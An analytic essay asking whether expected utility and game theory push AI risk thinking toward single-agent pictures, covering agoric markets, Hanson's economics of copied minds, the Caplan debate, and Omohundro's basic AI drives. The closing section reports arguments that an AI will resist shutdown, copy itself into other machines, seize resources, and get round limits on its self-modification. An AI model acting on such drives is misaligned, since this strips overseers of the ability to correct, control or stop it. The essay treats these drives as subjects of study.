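# Whether rational-choice tools entail single-agent framings of AI risk

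## The claim and the tools it concerns

Rational-choice theory is the mathematics that economists, and later many others, have used to describe agents who act on their preferences. An agent is anything a model treats as having one set of preferences and making choices, such as a person, a firm, a program or a government. Four parts of the theory recur in writing about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Expected utility theory describes one agent choosing under uncertainty. Game theory describes several agents whose results depend on each other's choices. Mechanism design covers how to write the rules for such agents, and economic growth models describe the output of a whole economy over time.

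From 1988 onwards, people applied these tools to AI and arrived at very different pictures. Some described one machine with one goal, powerful enough to override everybody else. Others described markets of competing programs, populations of copied human minds, or rival firms in a race. Several of these writers belonged to the same small circle. The single-agent framing is the picture in which one AI system with one goal causes the harm, and it is natural to suspect that the mathematics produced it.

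That suspicion has a strict form and a weak form. The strict form holds that rational-choice tools entail the single-agent framing, so anyone who uses them to reason about AI danger must arrive at it. The weak form holds only that the tools favour that framing by making it easier or more likely. One sound counterexample is enough to refute the strict form. The weak form is a claim about what people tend to do with the tools, so testing it requires looking at what they did, which this report does at the end of the historical record.

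Nobody seems to have defended the strict form in print, though the literature is large and informal and may contain a defence somewhere. The closest claim found is much milder. One passage in *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, treats utility maximisation as the core of goal-directed behaviour and multi-agency as something "one can throw on top of it". This is an undeveloped version of the weak form, which starts with one maximiser and treats other agents as an extra.

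Others have noticed the pattern that the suspicion tries to explain. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe that safety research has mostly tried to safeguard individual systems, on the assumption that a "monolithic" artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do any task that humans routinely do) will eventually appear. Their examples include training on human ratings of a model's answers and monitoring a model's written reasoning. They did not count papers, and they have an alternative to promote, in which general capability first emerges from groups of less capable agents. Still, the methods they list each apply to a single system. They do not blame rational-choice theory for this, and their own case for many agents is economic.

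A *singleton* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. It need not be a machine, since a world government would qualify. A *unipolar* future has a single dominant power, and a *multipolar* future has several powers of comparable strength. These terms describe who holds power in the outcome, not how many agents a model starts with, and much of the confusion about "single-agent" thinking comes from treating the two as the same.

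### Expected utility

The expected utility of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the umbrella example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should carry the umbrella. If the values were instead 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking free and dry, the outcomes would rank the same, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for carrying it. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to decide between risky options. Expected utility theory also requires numbers for how much better one outcome is than another, and an account of where those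 numbers come from.

The standard account comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, published in 1944, took as raw material an agent's preferences between prospects, including gambles that give one prospect with probability α and another with probability 1 − α. They imposed three groups of axioms:

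- **Ordering.** Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good (completeness). If it prefers *u* to *v* and *v* to *w*, it prefers *u* to *w* (transitivity).
- **Ordering and mixing.** If the agent prefers *v* to *u*, it prefers any gamble between the two to the certainty of *u*, and the certainty of *v* to any such gamble. If *w* ranks between them, a small enough chance of *v*, with *u* otherwise, still ranks below *w*, and a small enough chance of *u*, with *v* otherwise, still ranks above it (continuity).
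- **Algebra of mixing.** The order in which one lists the two parts of a gamble makes no difference. A gamble whose prize is another gamble equals the single gamble with the probabilities multiplied out.

Textbooks usually restate the axioms as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, where independence means that mixing the same third prospect into two options in the same proportion never reverses the agent's preference between them. The theorem is that if an agent's preferences meet the axioms, there is a function *U* from prospects to numbers such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher average *U*. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales differ.

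Utilities can be constructed by hand. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1. If the traveller finds a certain trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. If Amsterdam is instead set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok's utility becomes 4, but no decision changes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing for which taking averages is legitimate.

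The proof starts with a preference relation, which must have a holder, but the axioms do not specify who or what that holder is. Decision theorists usually have an individual person in mind, but a firm or a computer program would also do if its preferences satisfied the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern even wondered whether completeness holds for organisations as well as for individuals, and called it a question of fact. The holder of the preferences is therefore an input to the theorem.

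Von Neumann and Morgenstern stress that they are "considering only utilities experienced by one person". The restriction is on comparing utilities between people. The theorem gives each agent its own utility function on its own scale, and offers no way to say that Alice's 10 equals Bob's 10. It does not assume that Alice is the only agent, though a hasty reader might take the remark that way, and it can be applied to a hundred agents to give a hundred functions.

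An argument from this theorem to a single dangerous machine needs at least two further premises. The first is that advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the theorem, which needs no substantive assumptions, from the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will obey its axioms, which might well be false. The second premise is that there will be only one such system, or only one that matters. The economist Wim Naudé does not assume this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023), which applies expected utility theory both to the sub-goals that a single AI system might adopt and to coordination among several actors.

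### Games

Von Neumann and Morgenstern describe their attitude to utility as "mainly opportunistic". They wanted to reduce each participant's aims to one number so that they could study what interested them, how several people with different aims behave towards each other. Their theorem, the best-known piece of single-agent mathematics in the field, therefore began as a way to write down payoffs for games with several players.

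Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduce the problem through Robinson Crusoe. An economy of one isolated person, "or otherwise organized under a single will", has certain goods and wants, and must get the most satisfaction it can. This is an ordinary maximum problem, which may be laborious but raises no difficulty of principle. Chance events such as the weather add none, because Crusoe can assign them probabilities and average. A whole society counts as Crusoe if one will directs it. Someone who trades with others faces a different problem, because the result depends partly on the choices of people who are trying to maximise something else. They call this "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems" and insist that it is not a maximum problem at all.

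Von Neumann and Morgenstern also reject the idea that the trader could treat other people like the weather and assign probabilities to what they will do. The others are reasoning as well, and their choices reflect what they expect him to do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also distinguish two ways in which a model can grow. Giving one participant more variables to control makes the problem harder only technically, whereas adding a participant changes its character, so a three-person game differs fundamentally from a two-person one. In game theory, the modeller must specify the number of agents first.

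The usual solution concept today is *equilibrium*, which John Nash defined in general form in 1950. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. It need not be good for anybody, and a game can have several.

The distinction drawn with Crusoe is also central to a recent criticism of machine learning. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that the field's dominant methods treat other agents as part of the environment. The standard formalism, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount on future rewards, and fixed probabilities of moving from state to state. Once people and rival systems react to a deployed AI, those probabilities depend on the AI's own behaviour, and the right formalism is a Markov game, which has several players. The paper's term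 for modelling one optimiser acting on a passive world is "singleton framing", which is a different use of the word from Bostrom's. Trivedi and colleagues trace this habit to the training pipeline, with its static data and fixed benchmarks, and credit economics and game theory with having long understood what happens when other agents respond. Theirs is a position paper, and they argue for this diagnosis without measuring it. If they are right, the strict claim has the direction of influence backwards.

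### One owner or two

In a small example, two AI projects each choose between care and haste. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both rush, each gets 1.

| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each payoff can itself be an expected utility. The 1 might stand for a one-in-ten chance of something worth 10.

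Suppose one owner holds both projects and cares about their combined earnings. The four cells are worth 6, 4, 4 and 2, so the owner picks care for both. This is a single-agent problem, like Crusoe's. Now give the projects to two owners who each care only about their own earnings. If B is careful, A gets 4 from haste and 3 from care. If B hurries, A gets 1 from haste and 0 from care. Haste is better for A either way, and by symmetry for B, so both hurry and each earns 1. That is the only equilibrium, although both owners would prefer that both be careful and each earn 3.

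Both versions used the same payoffs and expected utility theory, and both assumed perfectly rational choice. They differed only in the number of deciders, and nothing in the mathematics determined that number. Utilities of different people can't be added without further assumptions, but the total of 6 is harmless here because the single owner does the adding on her own scale (or in money). With two owners, the total isn't needed.

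A toy game is enough to refute the strict form, because it applies the same tools to two agents and produces a danger that neither intends. It is no evidence about the weak form, because it can't show whether people use the single-agent or the two-agent version when they think about AI.

### Rules and growth

Mechanism design reverses game theory's task of predicting what players will do in a given game. The designer starts with the result she wants and looks for rules under which self-interested players will produce it. In the example, suppose an authority imposes a fine of 2 on any hasty project. Against a careful rival, haste now yields 2 and care yields 3. Against a hasty rival, haste yields −1 and care yields 0. Care is best for each owner whatever the other does, so both choose it and end up with 3.

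That fix works only if an authority can observe haste and collect the fine. Most of the theory's difficulty comes from cases where the designer cannot see what the players know. One classic solution is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. No bidder gains by misstating what the object is worth to them, so the seller learns the bidders' true values without having to trust them. A mechanism-design model has a designer and one or more players whose interests differ from hers. When the designer delegates a task to a single player, economists call it a principal–agent model. Mechanism design can therefore model a lone AI system, but the model still has at least two parties.

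Growth models look least like the other tools. They usually treat an economy's output as depending on its capital stock, labour and level of technology, and trace how these build up over the years. They commonly assume that the households and firms behind these totals are numerous and each too small to affect prices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that participants under free competition face conditions they cannot influence, and so behave like "a number of Robinson Crusoes". A growth model can thus contain millions of agents who do not interact strategically.

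They also doubted that large numbers guarantee this result. If big groups act together, the decisive dealings may take place between a few coalitions, however many individuals there are. For AI, the corresponding question is whether one project could come to own most of the capital or the technology. A modeller can assume this or not, because an equation for total output does not determine it.

### Where the tools came from

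This mathematics is older than the rationalist milieu, the overlapping circle of the Extropians mailing list, the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI). People who first meet it in arguments about AI may think it originated there. Von Neumann published the first phase of his theory of games in a German mathematics journal in 1928. His book with Morgenstern, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, followed in 1944. Its publisher, Princeton University Press, credits it with founding game theory, which others have since applied to subjects as varied as arms races, vaccination policy and baseball salaries. Mechanism design grew out of post-war economics, and three economists, Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, shared the 2007 Nobel memorial prize for laying its foundations. The Extropians list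 dates from the 1990s and the rest of the milieu from 2000 or later.

Writers on AI risk borrowed their tools from the tradition founded by *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. That book had already treated the single decision-maker as a Robinson Crusoe case and called the study of that case "of much more limited value to economic theory" than even critics of that approach had supposed. The borrowers could choose which part of the tradition to use and how many agents to model.

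## Markets of programs and copied minds, 1988 to 2016

In *Markets and Computation* (1988), the computer scientist Mark Miller and the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that large computer systems should allocate their resources by internal trade. An operating system normally works like a central planner, deciding which program runs next and what stays in memory by rules its designers fixed in advance. Miller and Drexler thought this suited a small machine with one user, but argued that it would fail on big networks where programs belong to different owners and knowledge of what matters most is scattered among thousands of programmers. They took this argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no planner can gather what everyone on the spot knows, whereas prices summarise it for everybody. They called their market-based software *agoric*, after the Greek word for a marketplace.

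### Programs that pay rent

The traders in an agoric system are what programmers call objects, pieces of software that keep their internal workings private and communicate with others by sending messages. An object can be a ten-line routine or a large expert system. The owners of the machines charge objects for processor time and storage. Each object passes its costs on to the object it serves, perhaps adding a royalty, until the human user is charged. A payment only moves a number from one account to another, and if the user also owns the machine, the money circulates inside it.

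An auction gives processor time to the highest bidder, and an object can have its bid rise automatically until it gets a turn. Objects also pay rent for memory. An object that needs another one kept in memory pays it a retainer, and the system evicts objects that nobody wants because they cannot pay their rent. Prices also settle questions that a fixed rule handles badly, such as whether a program should store a result or recompute it for each request. If ten requests arrive an hour and each recomputation costs 0.5, storing the result is worthwhile while the rent is below 5 an hour. If other programs bid the rent up to 6, the program should discard the result.

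Miller and Drexler contrast this with the common scheduler that gives every running process an equal turn. A program can get more than its share of turns by starting extra copies of itself, whereas in a market each copy has to pay for the resources it uses.

### Coase's question

Miller and Drexler wrote that the first programs on the first computers were "like Robinson Crusoe on an empty island", the image von Neumann and Morgenstern had used for the problem with one decision-maker. They then took up a question the economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937, which was why firms exist, with managers giving orders and hardly anyone trading, if prices coordinate production so well. They did not conclude that all later computing should be organized as a market.

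Coase answered that using a market has costs. Buyers and sellers have to find each other, negotiate, keep accounts and establish trust. A firm avoids most of these transaction costs internally and spreads the rest over fewer, larger deals with outsiders. The same reasoning applies to software. If it costs 1 to negotiate and record a sale, a routine's service worth 0.2 can't be sold profitably. A program that bundles a thousand such routines, and commands them without negotiating, can sell their combined service for 200 at the same transaction cost. Miller and Drexler therefore expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", with competition among programs setting the size of the islands.

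Economics therefore has its own theory of the unit of analysis. Where one planner ends and trade begins depends on the cost of trading compared with the cost of directing, and technology can change both. If directing cost less than trading at every scale, firms would absorb one another until one was left. Miller and Drexler expected the opposite for large systems, because they thought a planner would run short of both computation and knowledge. That was an empirical judgement, and their direct evidence for it was thin. They cited laboratory auctions in which people with very little information quickly reached theoretically optimal prices, and an experiment in which Spencer Star got similar results from simple trading programs. These results make it plausible that simple software can take part in a market, but the experiments didn't compare a market with a good central scheduler on the same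 job. Miller and Drexler conceded that nobody had built an agoric system, and attributed this partly to the overhead of accounting, which small systems cannot justify.

### Intelligence without a goal

*Markets and Computation* bears most directly on AI in a short discussion of what it means to call a market intelligent. In an intelligence test, the examiner sets the goals and provides the time, and the score measures how well the person achieves those goals. Miller and Drexler proposed judging a society in the same way, by the range of goals individuals can achieve through it and how quickly and cheaply they can do so. By this measure, the computer industry is far more intelligent than any engineer in it. Its members have many different goals, but "the system as a whole will typically have no goals". On their view, intelligence can exist without individuality, consciousness or will.

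Anyone who infers that a very capable system has a dangerous goal needs a premise linking the capability to the goal. Miller and Drexler did not write about AI as a danger, though, and they did not show that a market without a goal must be harmless. They expected consumers' spending to steer the market towards human purposes, which depends on who holds the money.

Their market also depends on rules that no participant can break. Human law can only punish theft, but a well-built computer system can make it impossible for one object to read or alter another. Miller and Drexler recognized that if the protective rules run as a layer on top of an insecure system, programs written beneath that layer can bypass it and do anything to the objects above. The model continues to have many agents because nobody can get beneath the rules.

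### Copying a contract lawyer

Six years later, Robin Hanson asked what would happen if the thing that copied itself were a person. Hanson had spent nine years on computer research, much of it in AI, before starting a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. In *Robin Hanson*, a Future Thinkers podcast interview about his later book, he recalled going home for his first Christmas vacation and trying to apply the basic economics he had been learning to this unusual case. The resulting essay, *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), is dated 8 March 1994, which fits his recollection. It appeared in *Extropy*, the magazine of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Hanson thanked about twenty people, including Mark Miller, for comments and discussion, and noted that many of the discussions took place on the Extropians mailing list. The essay thus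 drew on both the Extropians and his first-year economics, and its dates can't separate the two influences.

An upload, or emulated mind, is a computer model of one particular brain. Its makers need to know how each small part of the brain responds to signals and how the parts connect, but not how the whole brain thinks. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine without reading it. His main premise was that writing a human-level AI from scratch would be harder, so uploads would arrive first. He called this his impression from nine years in AI research and said that many of his colleagues disagreed.

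An upload can do a person's job, so there is money in making one. A copy of a trained upload needs no childhood or schooling and can start work at once. Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer deciding whether to allow a copy of herself. She may agree if the copy's expected wage is above the minimum income she thinks would make its life worth living. If the wage is far enough above that minimum, she may agree even when the copy starts out in debt for its own computer and body, because it can repay the loan and still prefer existing. Lenders then have a reason to finance copies. As the copies look for work, wages in the trade fall until they reach the lowest level that any capable upload will accept.

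Hanson's argument needs only a few uploads who would agree to be copied into such a life. Many might refuse, and they would then make up a small part of the workforce. In a footnote, he defined "a few" as enough that they could not conspire to keep their wages high, which is the argument's premise about the number of agents.

### Who decides how many copies to make

A small example shows how much depends on that footnote. Suppose the wage for contract lawyers is 100 − N/1000, where N is the number at work. With 10,000 lawyers the wage is 90, and with 50,000 it is 50. One upload will accept any life that pays at least 20, which covers her hardware and whatever else she needs for life to be worth living.

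If every copy is free to make more copies, copying continues until the wage falls to 20. That happens when 100 − N/1000 = 20, or at 80,000 lawyers. A human lawyer who refuses to work for less than 50 loses her job when N passes 50,000. No single copy could have prevented the wage from falling to 20, though none of the 80,000 wanted it to.

Suppose the family of copies decides together how many members it should have. Each additional lawyer lowers the wage by 0.001, which a copy acting alone hardly notices, but with 40,000 copies the family loses 40 in total. The wage at that point is 60, and 40 is also what the new copy would earn above her minimum. The family therefore stops at 40,000 copies, with each member earning three times as much as under free copying.

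In the cases between these two, several families compete. The table gives the equilibrium in each case, assuming that every family chooses its own number of copies and accepts the same minimum of 20.

| Who decides on copies | Copies | Wage | Total earned above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy for itself | 80,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Nine rival families | 72,000 | 28 | 576,000 |
| Two rival families | about 53,300 | about 47 | about 1,420,000 |
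| One family | 40,000 | 60 | 1,600,000 |

As with the two AI projects that had one owner or two, only the number of deciders differs from row to row.

Hanson himself discussed such families. Training the first upload in a trade is expensive and copying her afterwards is cheap, as with software. If training had cost 1,000,000 in the example, unrestricted copying would never recover that cost, because competition drives earnings down to the minimum. He therefore expected some families to centralise decisions about how many copies to make "to control prices", so that no single copy was free to make more, and others to rely on informal understandings.

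It is less clear whether a family could hold to such a limit. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, later pointed out that a contract doesn't enforce itself. A copy who must choose between a low wage and deletion has a strong reason to undercut her relatives and little to lose by breaking the agreement. Outsiders could also undercut the family, whose wage of 60 lasts only while no other capable upload is ready to work for 50. A family that does hold together is one agent in the model, however many bodies or computers it occupies. Hanson made free copying his main case and treated centralised families as a variation on it.

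### Which uploads would come to dominate

Falling wages would also favor uploads willing to live on little, who would multiply. Because a copy inherits its original's values far more reliably than a child does, Hanson expected evolution, which had been too slow to matter to modern societies, to become a strong force again. Investors would speed it up by looking for candidates with unusual and pliable values, since their copies would be most likely to repay their loans. The uploads that came to dominate would value life even when it was hard, and would mind "death" less if a recent copy survived, much as people today don't greatly mind forgetting a party where they were drunk.

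Over many rounds of copying, selection would favour lineages whose choices brought the highest long-run return, not simply the poorest or the most fertile. A lineage that copied itself recklessly would grow at first but then lose out because it would waste its wealth. Hanson suggested in a footnote that evolution should favour values that are roughly risk-neutral over the long term, and that this seems to imply roughly logarithmic utility for gains over short, independent periods. Logarithmic utility weighs heavily against ruin. A bet that triples a lineage's wealth or wipes it out, with equal odds, has a positive expected gain every time, but a lineage that stakes everything on it ten times in a row has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. In this argument the utility function results from competition among many lineages, whereas a theorist of a single machine usually has to assume one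 at the start.

Hanson thought ordinary people could benefit. Their wages would fall, but the total value of capital would rise, so anyone who owned a mix of assets could stop working and still get richer. He preferred taxing uploads and copies to banning them, with the proceeds going to those who lost out. He also argued against delay. If hardware kept improving while politicians held uploading back, the first uploads would be faster and cheaper to copy, and copies of a few dozen people might fill nearly every job.

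Hanson then took up the fear that uploads would seize everything by force. He compared them to short people, who could in principle rise up and kill all the tall people. Most societies contain many groups that could take power if their members coordinated, he argued, but such revolts are rare. Short people know that blond people might be next, and many of their friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters. He concluded that the safest policy was to let uploads live, work, borrow and lend among everyone else, and that treating them as property would be especially unwise. A footnote extends the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

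The comparison is reassuring only to the extent that uploads resemble short people. Copies have much more in common than height, since they share memories, habits and values up to the moment they split, and Hanson himself expected some families of copies to be very loyal to one another. If coordination is what stops most groups from taking over, a loyal family of a million copies is a harder case than any he used for comparison. His argument about integration is stronger because it holds even if the uploads can cooperate, provided they have more to lose than to gain from taking over.

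### From one trade to a whole economy

On 30 September 1998 Hanson, by then a postdoctoral scholar in health policy at Berkeley, told the Extropians list that he had finally done a formal analysis. His announcement, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), described a simple growth model whose results confirmed the simple intuitions. The paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), leaves out the lawyer and her family and uses only totals.

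Total output Y depends on general technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

The exponents measure roughly how much each input matters. Hanson made one change to the textbook model: he counted labour as the sum of human workers and machines able to replace them. He also assumed that the price of computers falls steadily and that investors put their money wherever the return is highest.

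While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, because human labour is cheaper. Wages rise with output per person, as they have in recent centuries. Once computers are cheap enough for a machine worker to earn more than an ordinary computer of the same price, investors build machine workers until the difference disappears. From then on, the wage for any worker, human or machine, falls with the price of computers.

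The effect on growth is a matter of arithmetic. Hanson set the exponents at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. He let the human population grow by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, and had computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 0.347 a year. Before machine workers appear, the yearly growth rate is

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3%.

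Afterwards labour is something that factories can make. Its 0.25 joins the computers' 0.02, and human population growth drops out:

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45%.

Output would then double about every 18 months, while wages would halve about every two years. Human incomes could still rise if people kept a fixed share of the capital. In one of Hanson's variations, a few jobs stay reserved for humans, so human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, and output doubles every 27 months. The result is much the same if machines take over jobs one type at a time. If technology improves through experience of production, even a small move towards machine labour means that growth keeps accelerating and never settles at a steady rate. Hanson left this version out of his main estimates. In *Re*, a reply to list member Doug Bailey, Hanson (1998) explained that economists agree less about how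 to model such feedback and that it makes large changes in growth easier to get.

A premise also fixes the number of agents here, though it is harder to see than in the lawyer's story. The competitive wage and the investors who close every gap between returns both presuppose many owners, none of whom can set a price. A single owner of all the machines would hold back supply, like the single family in the table. The model also has no term for what the machines want or who controls them. When another reader asked why he had assumed slavery, Hanson (1998), in *Re*, answered that he hadn't, and that slavery would make no difference to his results. The equations hold whether the machines are free workers paying off their loans or the property of investors. A growth model of this kind can therefore describe a very large population of minds without specifying how many of them make their own decisions.

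Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later argued with Hanson at length over whether one AI could overtake everyone else, was among those who answered the 1998 announcement. In his reply (Yudkowsky 1998, *Re*), he set aside his "personal objections" and recommended an essay by Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security, which he thought used essentially the same assumptions.

### *The Age of Em*

Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, gave a popular version of the growth argument, and Oxford University Press published his book *The Age of Em* in 2016. The book supposes that brain emulations, which he now called *ems*, have become cheap, and uses standard results from economics and other fields to work out the consequences over nearly 400 pages. Ems crowd into a few dense cities. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, the economy doubles every month or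 so, and the era lasts a year or two in ordinary time. Wages again fall to roughly the cost of running an em's hardware. Copies of the same person form clans, and Scott Alexander's *Book Review* in Slate Star Codex quotes Hanson's suggestion that these would be natural units for finance, law and political representation.

According to the method summary on the *Age of Em* website, markets are "usually assumed to be competitive with low regulation". Hanson had explained why four years earlier in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), a talk at the Singularity Institute's Singularity Summit. "I'm not saying there won't be concentrations of power," he told the audience. He chose low regulation and competition because economists predict best in that case and use it as the reference point for everything else. In the Future Thinkers interview, he similarly explained that economists start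 with supply and demand, which assumes many buyers and sellers who each have little influence on the price, and add complications later.

These statements show that Hanson's unit of analysis, a crowd of competing ems, follows from a working assumption of his profession. He adopted it knowingly, on top of a guess about which technology comes first. He also argued separately that the result is robust, because even a few dozen willing people would be enough to fill the economy with their copies, and regulation strong enough to raise wages tenfold would have to be global and intrusive and would still leave a world very unlike the present one. Hanson did not claim much certainty. Alexander quotes him as expecting the analysis to inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% otherwise. Alexander worried about the competitive premise, because Hanson often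 predicts that a more competitive future will settle on efficient institutions, which Alexander considers a dangerous way to forecast.

### Caplan's objections

The most useful test of the premises came from Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University. Writing on Econlib in June 2016, he took the technology as given and made ten objections. Some were about wording. The most substantive concerned who would be copied, who would own the copies, how fast the economy could grow, and whether humans would survive.

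Caplan expected the people doing the copying to choose the most "robot-like" humans available, meaning humble workaholics who obey without complaint. He also saw nothing to stop them from using threats and pain, as the Nazi and Soviet labour systems had. He later explained the economics on his blog, Bet On It, arguing that most people would not regard ems as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would at first control which brains were copied and the conditions the copies woke up in. In his view, an employer's only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that the employer can't tell how able they are. With ems, the employer could find out by running a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives and seeing what they managed.

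Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour, and that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates by torture. He then read the literature on the economics of slavery and reported in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that he still could not find a rationale for the claim that all ems would be slaves. Hanson has better evidence on the personalities of good workers, since Caplan cited little beyond a general pointer to the slavery literature. His position on the law is weaker, because whether courts would treat ems as persons is a political question that labour economics doesn't answer.

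Caplan and Hanson tried to measure their disagreement. Caplan had estimated that at least 90% of the book's details were wrong if the most docile people got copied and then enslaved. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and after doing so Caplan lowered his figure to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson went through the 23 passages Caplan had picked. He set four aside as misreadings or otherwise not real disagreements, and found 12 disputed claims among the remaining 19, or 63%. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's premise that ems would be robot-like, and without those only 31% would be in dispute. Both counts are partisan and the sample is tiny, but the two men agreed that much of the difference came from a premise about which people get copied.

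That premise also changes who the agents are. Hanson describes trillions of ems that own things, borrow, quarrel and choose, while Caplan's ems own nothing and their human owners make the decisions. The two economists came from the same department and applied the same tools to the same imagined technology, but they disagreed about whom to model as decision-makers.

Caplan gave a monthly doubling of the economy a near-zero prior probability, writing that zoning rules alone could prevent it, even without considering scarce minerals. Hanson had argued partly from 3D printers that can already print about half of their own parts in three days, which suggests that factories could copy themselves within weeks or months, and partly from earlier jumps in growth, such as the shift from farming to industry. He replied that a sceptic could have said the same before each of those jumps, and that his book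 starts after people have overcome the obstacles. This leaves Caplan's point standing as an objection to the timing, since a self-copying printer is weak evidence about how quickly people could build mines and power stations or get planning permission.

The last exchange was about extinction. *The Age of Em* offers the hope that ordinary humans will be treated like today's retirees, whom workers do not kill and rob because doing so would threaten the legal and financial order that workers also rely on. Caplan replied in his Econlib review that ems live through millennia in one human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over a human year would be around 40%. His figure requires about 100 generations. At Hanson's typical speed of a thousand subjective years per year, with 25 years to a generation, there would be about 40, and the risk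 would be about 18%. The calculation also treats each generation's risk as independent of what came before, although habits of respecting property might strengthen or weaken over time. Still, a small risk per generation adds up when generations pass this quickly, and the comparison with retirees doesn't remove it.

Hanson accepted much of this. He wrote that a reasonable hope is not the same as "don't worry", and that he could say little about what would happen after the first year or two. In October 2016 he and Caplan debated at the Soho Forum in New York. According to Creators' *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, the resolution was that robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages. Caplan afterwards wrote on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he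 had meant to say at most 30%. Caplan thought that ems bred for docility would pose no serious threat even in the long run, so Hanson, who envisioned trillions of competing agents, allowed for the greater danger.

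## From expected utility to one dangerous machine, 2007 to 2023

Hanson's models contain many agents because he started from wages and prices. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher with a doctorate in physics, started from a single program that can rewrite itself. He analyzed it with the expected utility theorem, which is equally standard economics. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build such software, and he sat on the advisory board of the Singularity Institute. He presented his analysis at the institute's Singularity Summit in September 2007 and set it out in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007).

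The better-known version is Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which begins with a chess-playing robot. He argued that without special precautions, the robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, even if nobody programs it to do so. Bostrom later refined the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals.

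### Why a program would acquire a utility function

Omohundro argued that breaking the axioms of expected utility theory leaves an AI system with *vulnerabilities*, by which he meant anything that uses up its resources with no benefit by its own standards. He did not assume that AI systems would satisfy the axioms. He told the Summit audience that it is hard to insist on this for a system that evolved in some complicated way (transcript, Self-Aware Systems 2007).

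Omohundro's simplest case is a system that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. If each leg costs $4 in fuel, the system pays $12 for every lap and ends up where it began. Similarly, a bookmaker can offer a person with inconsistent betting odds a set of bets that each look acceptable but together lose money whatever happens. Omohundro concluded that an agent with no such vulnerabilities must behave as if it maximised expected utility.

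Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes its axioms and does not address waste. The claim that every violation exposes an agent to loss is an addition, and Omohundro supported it better for some axioms than for others. His driving example covers circular preferences. He defended completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options, only briefly. In a talk at the Foresight Vision Weekend in November 2007, also transcribed by Self-Aware Systems (2007), he said it was reasonable because a system might face a choice between any two outcomes and would have to choose. But an agent that must choose will pick something whether or not it has a preference. Critics later concentrated on this gap.

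Omohundro also had to explain why a system would remove its vulnerabilities. He described a male bird that mistook its reflection in his car's shiny bumper for a rival and attacked it for hours a day for a month. Had the species evolved among shiny bumpers, selection would have removed the habit. Evolution and markets correct only the irrationalities that something is currently exploiting, whereas a program that can inspect its own code can look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. It also has a reason to look, because an improvement made now benefits everything it does later. He argued in his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) that restrictions on self-modification would not hold for long, since a program that cannot edit its own code could build a helper or run better code on top of the old.

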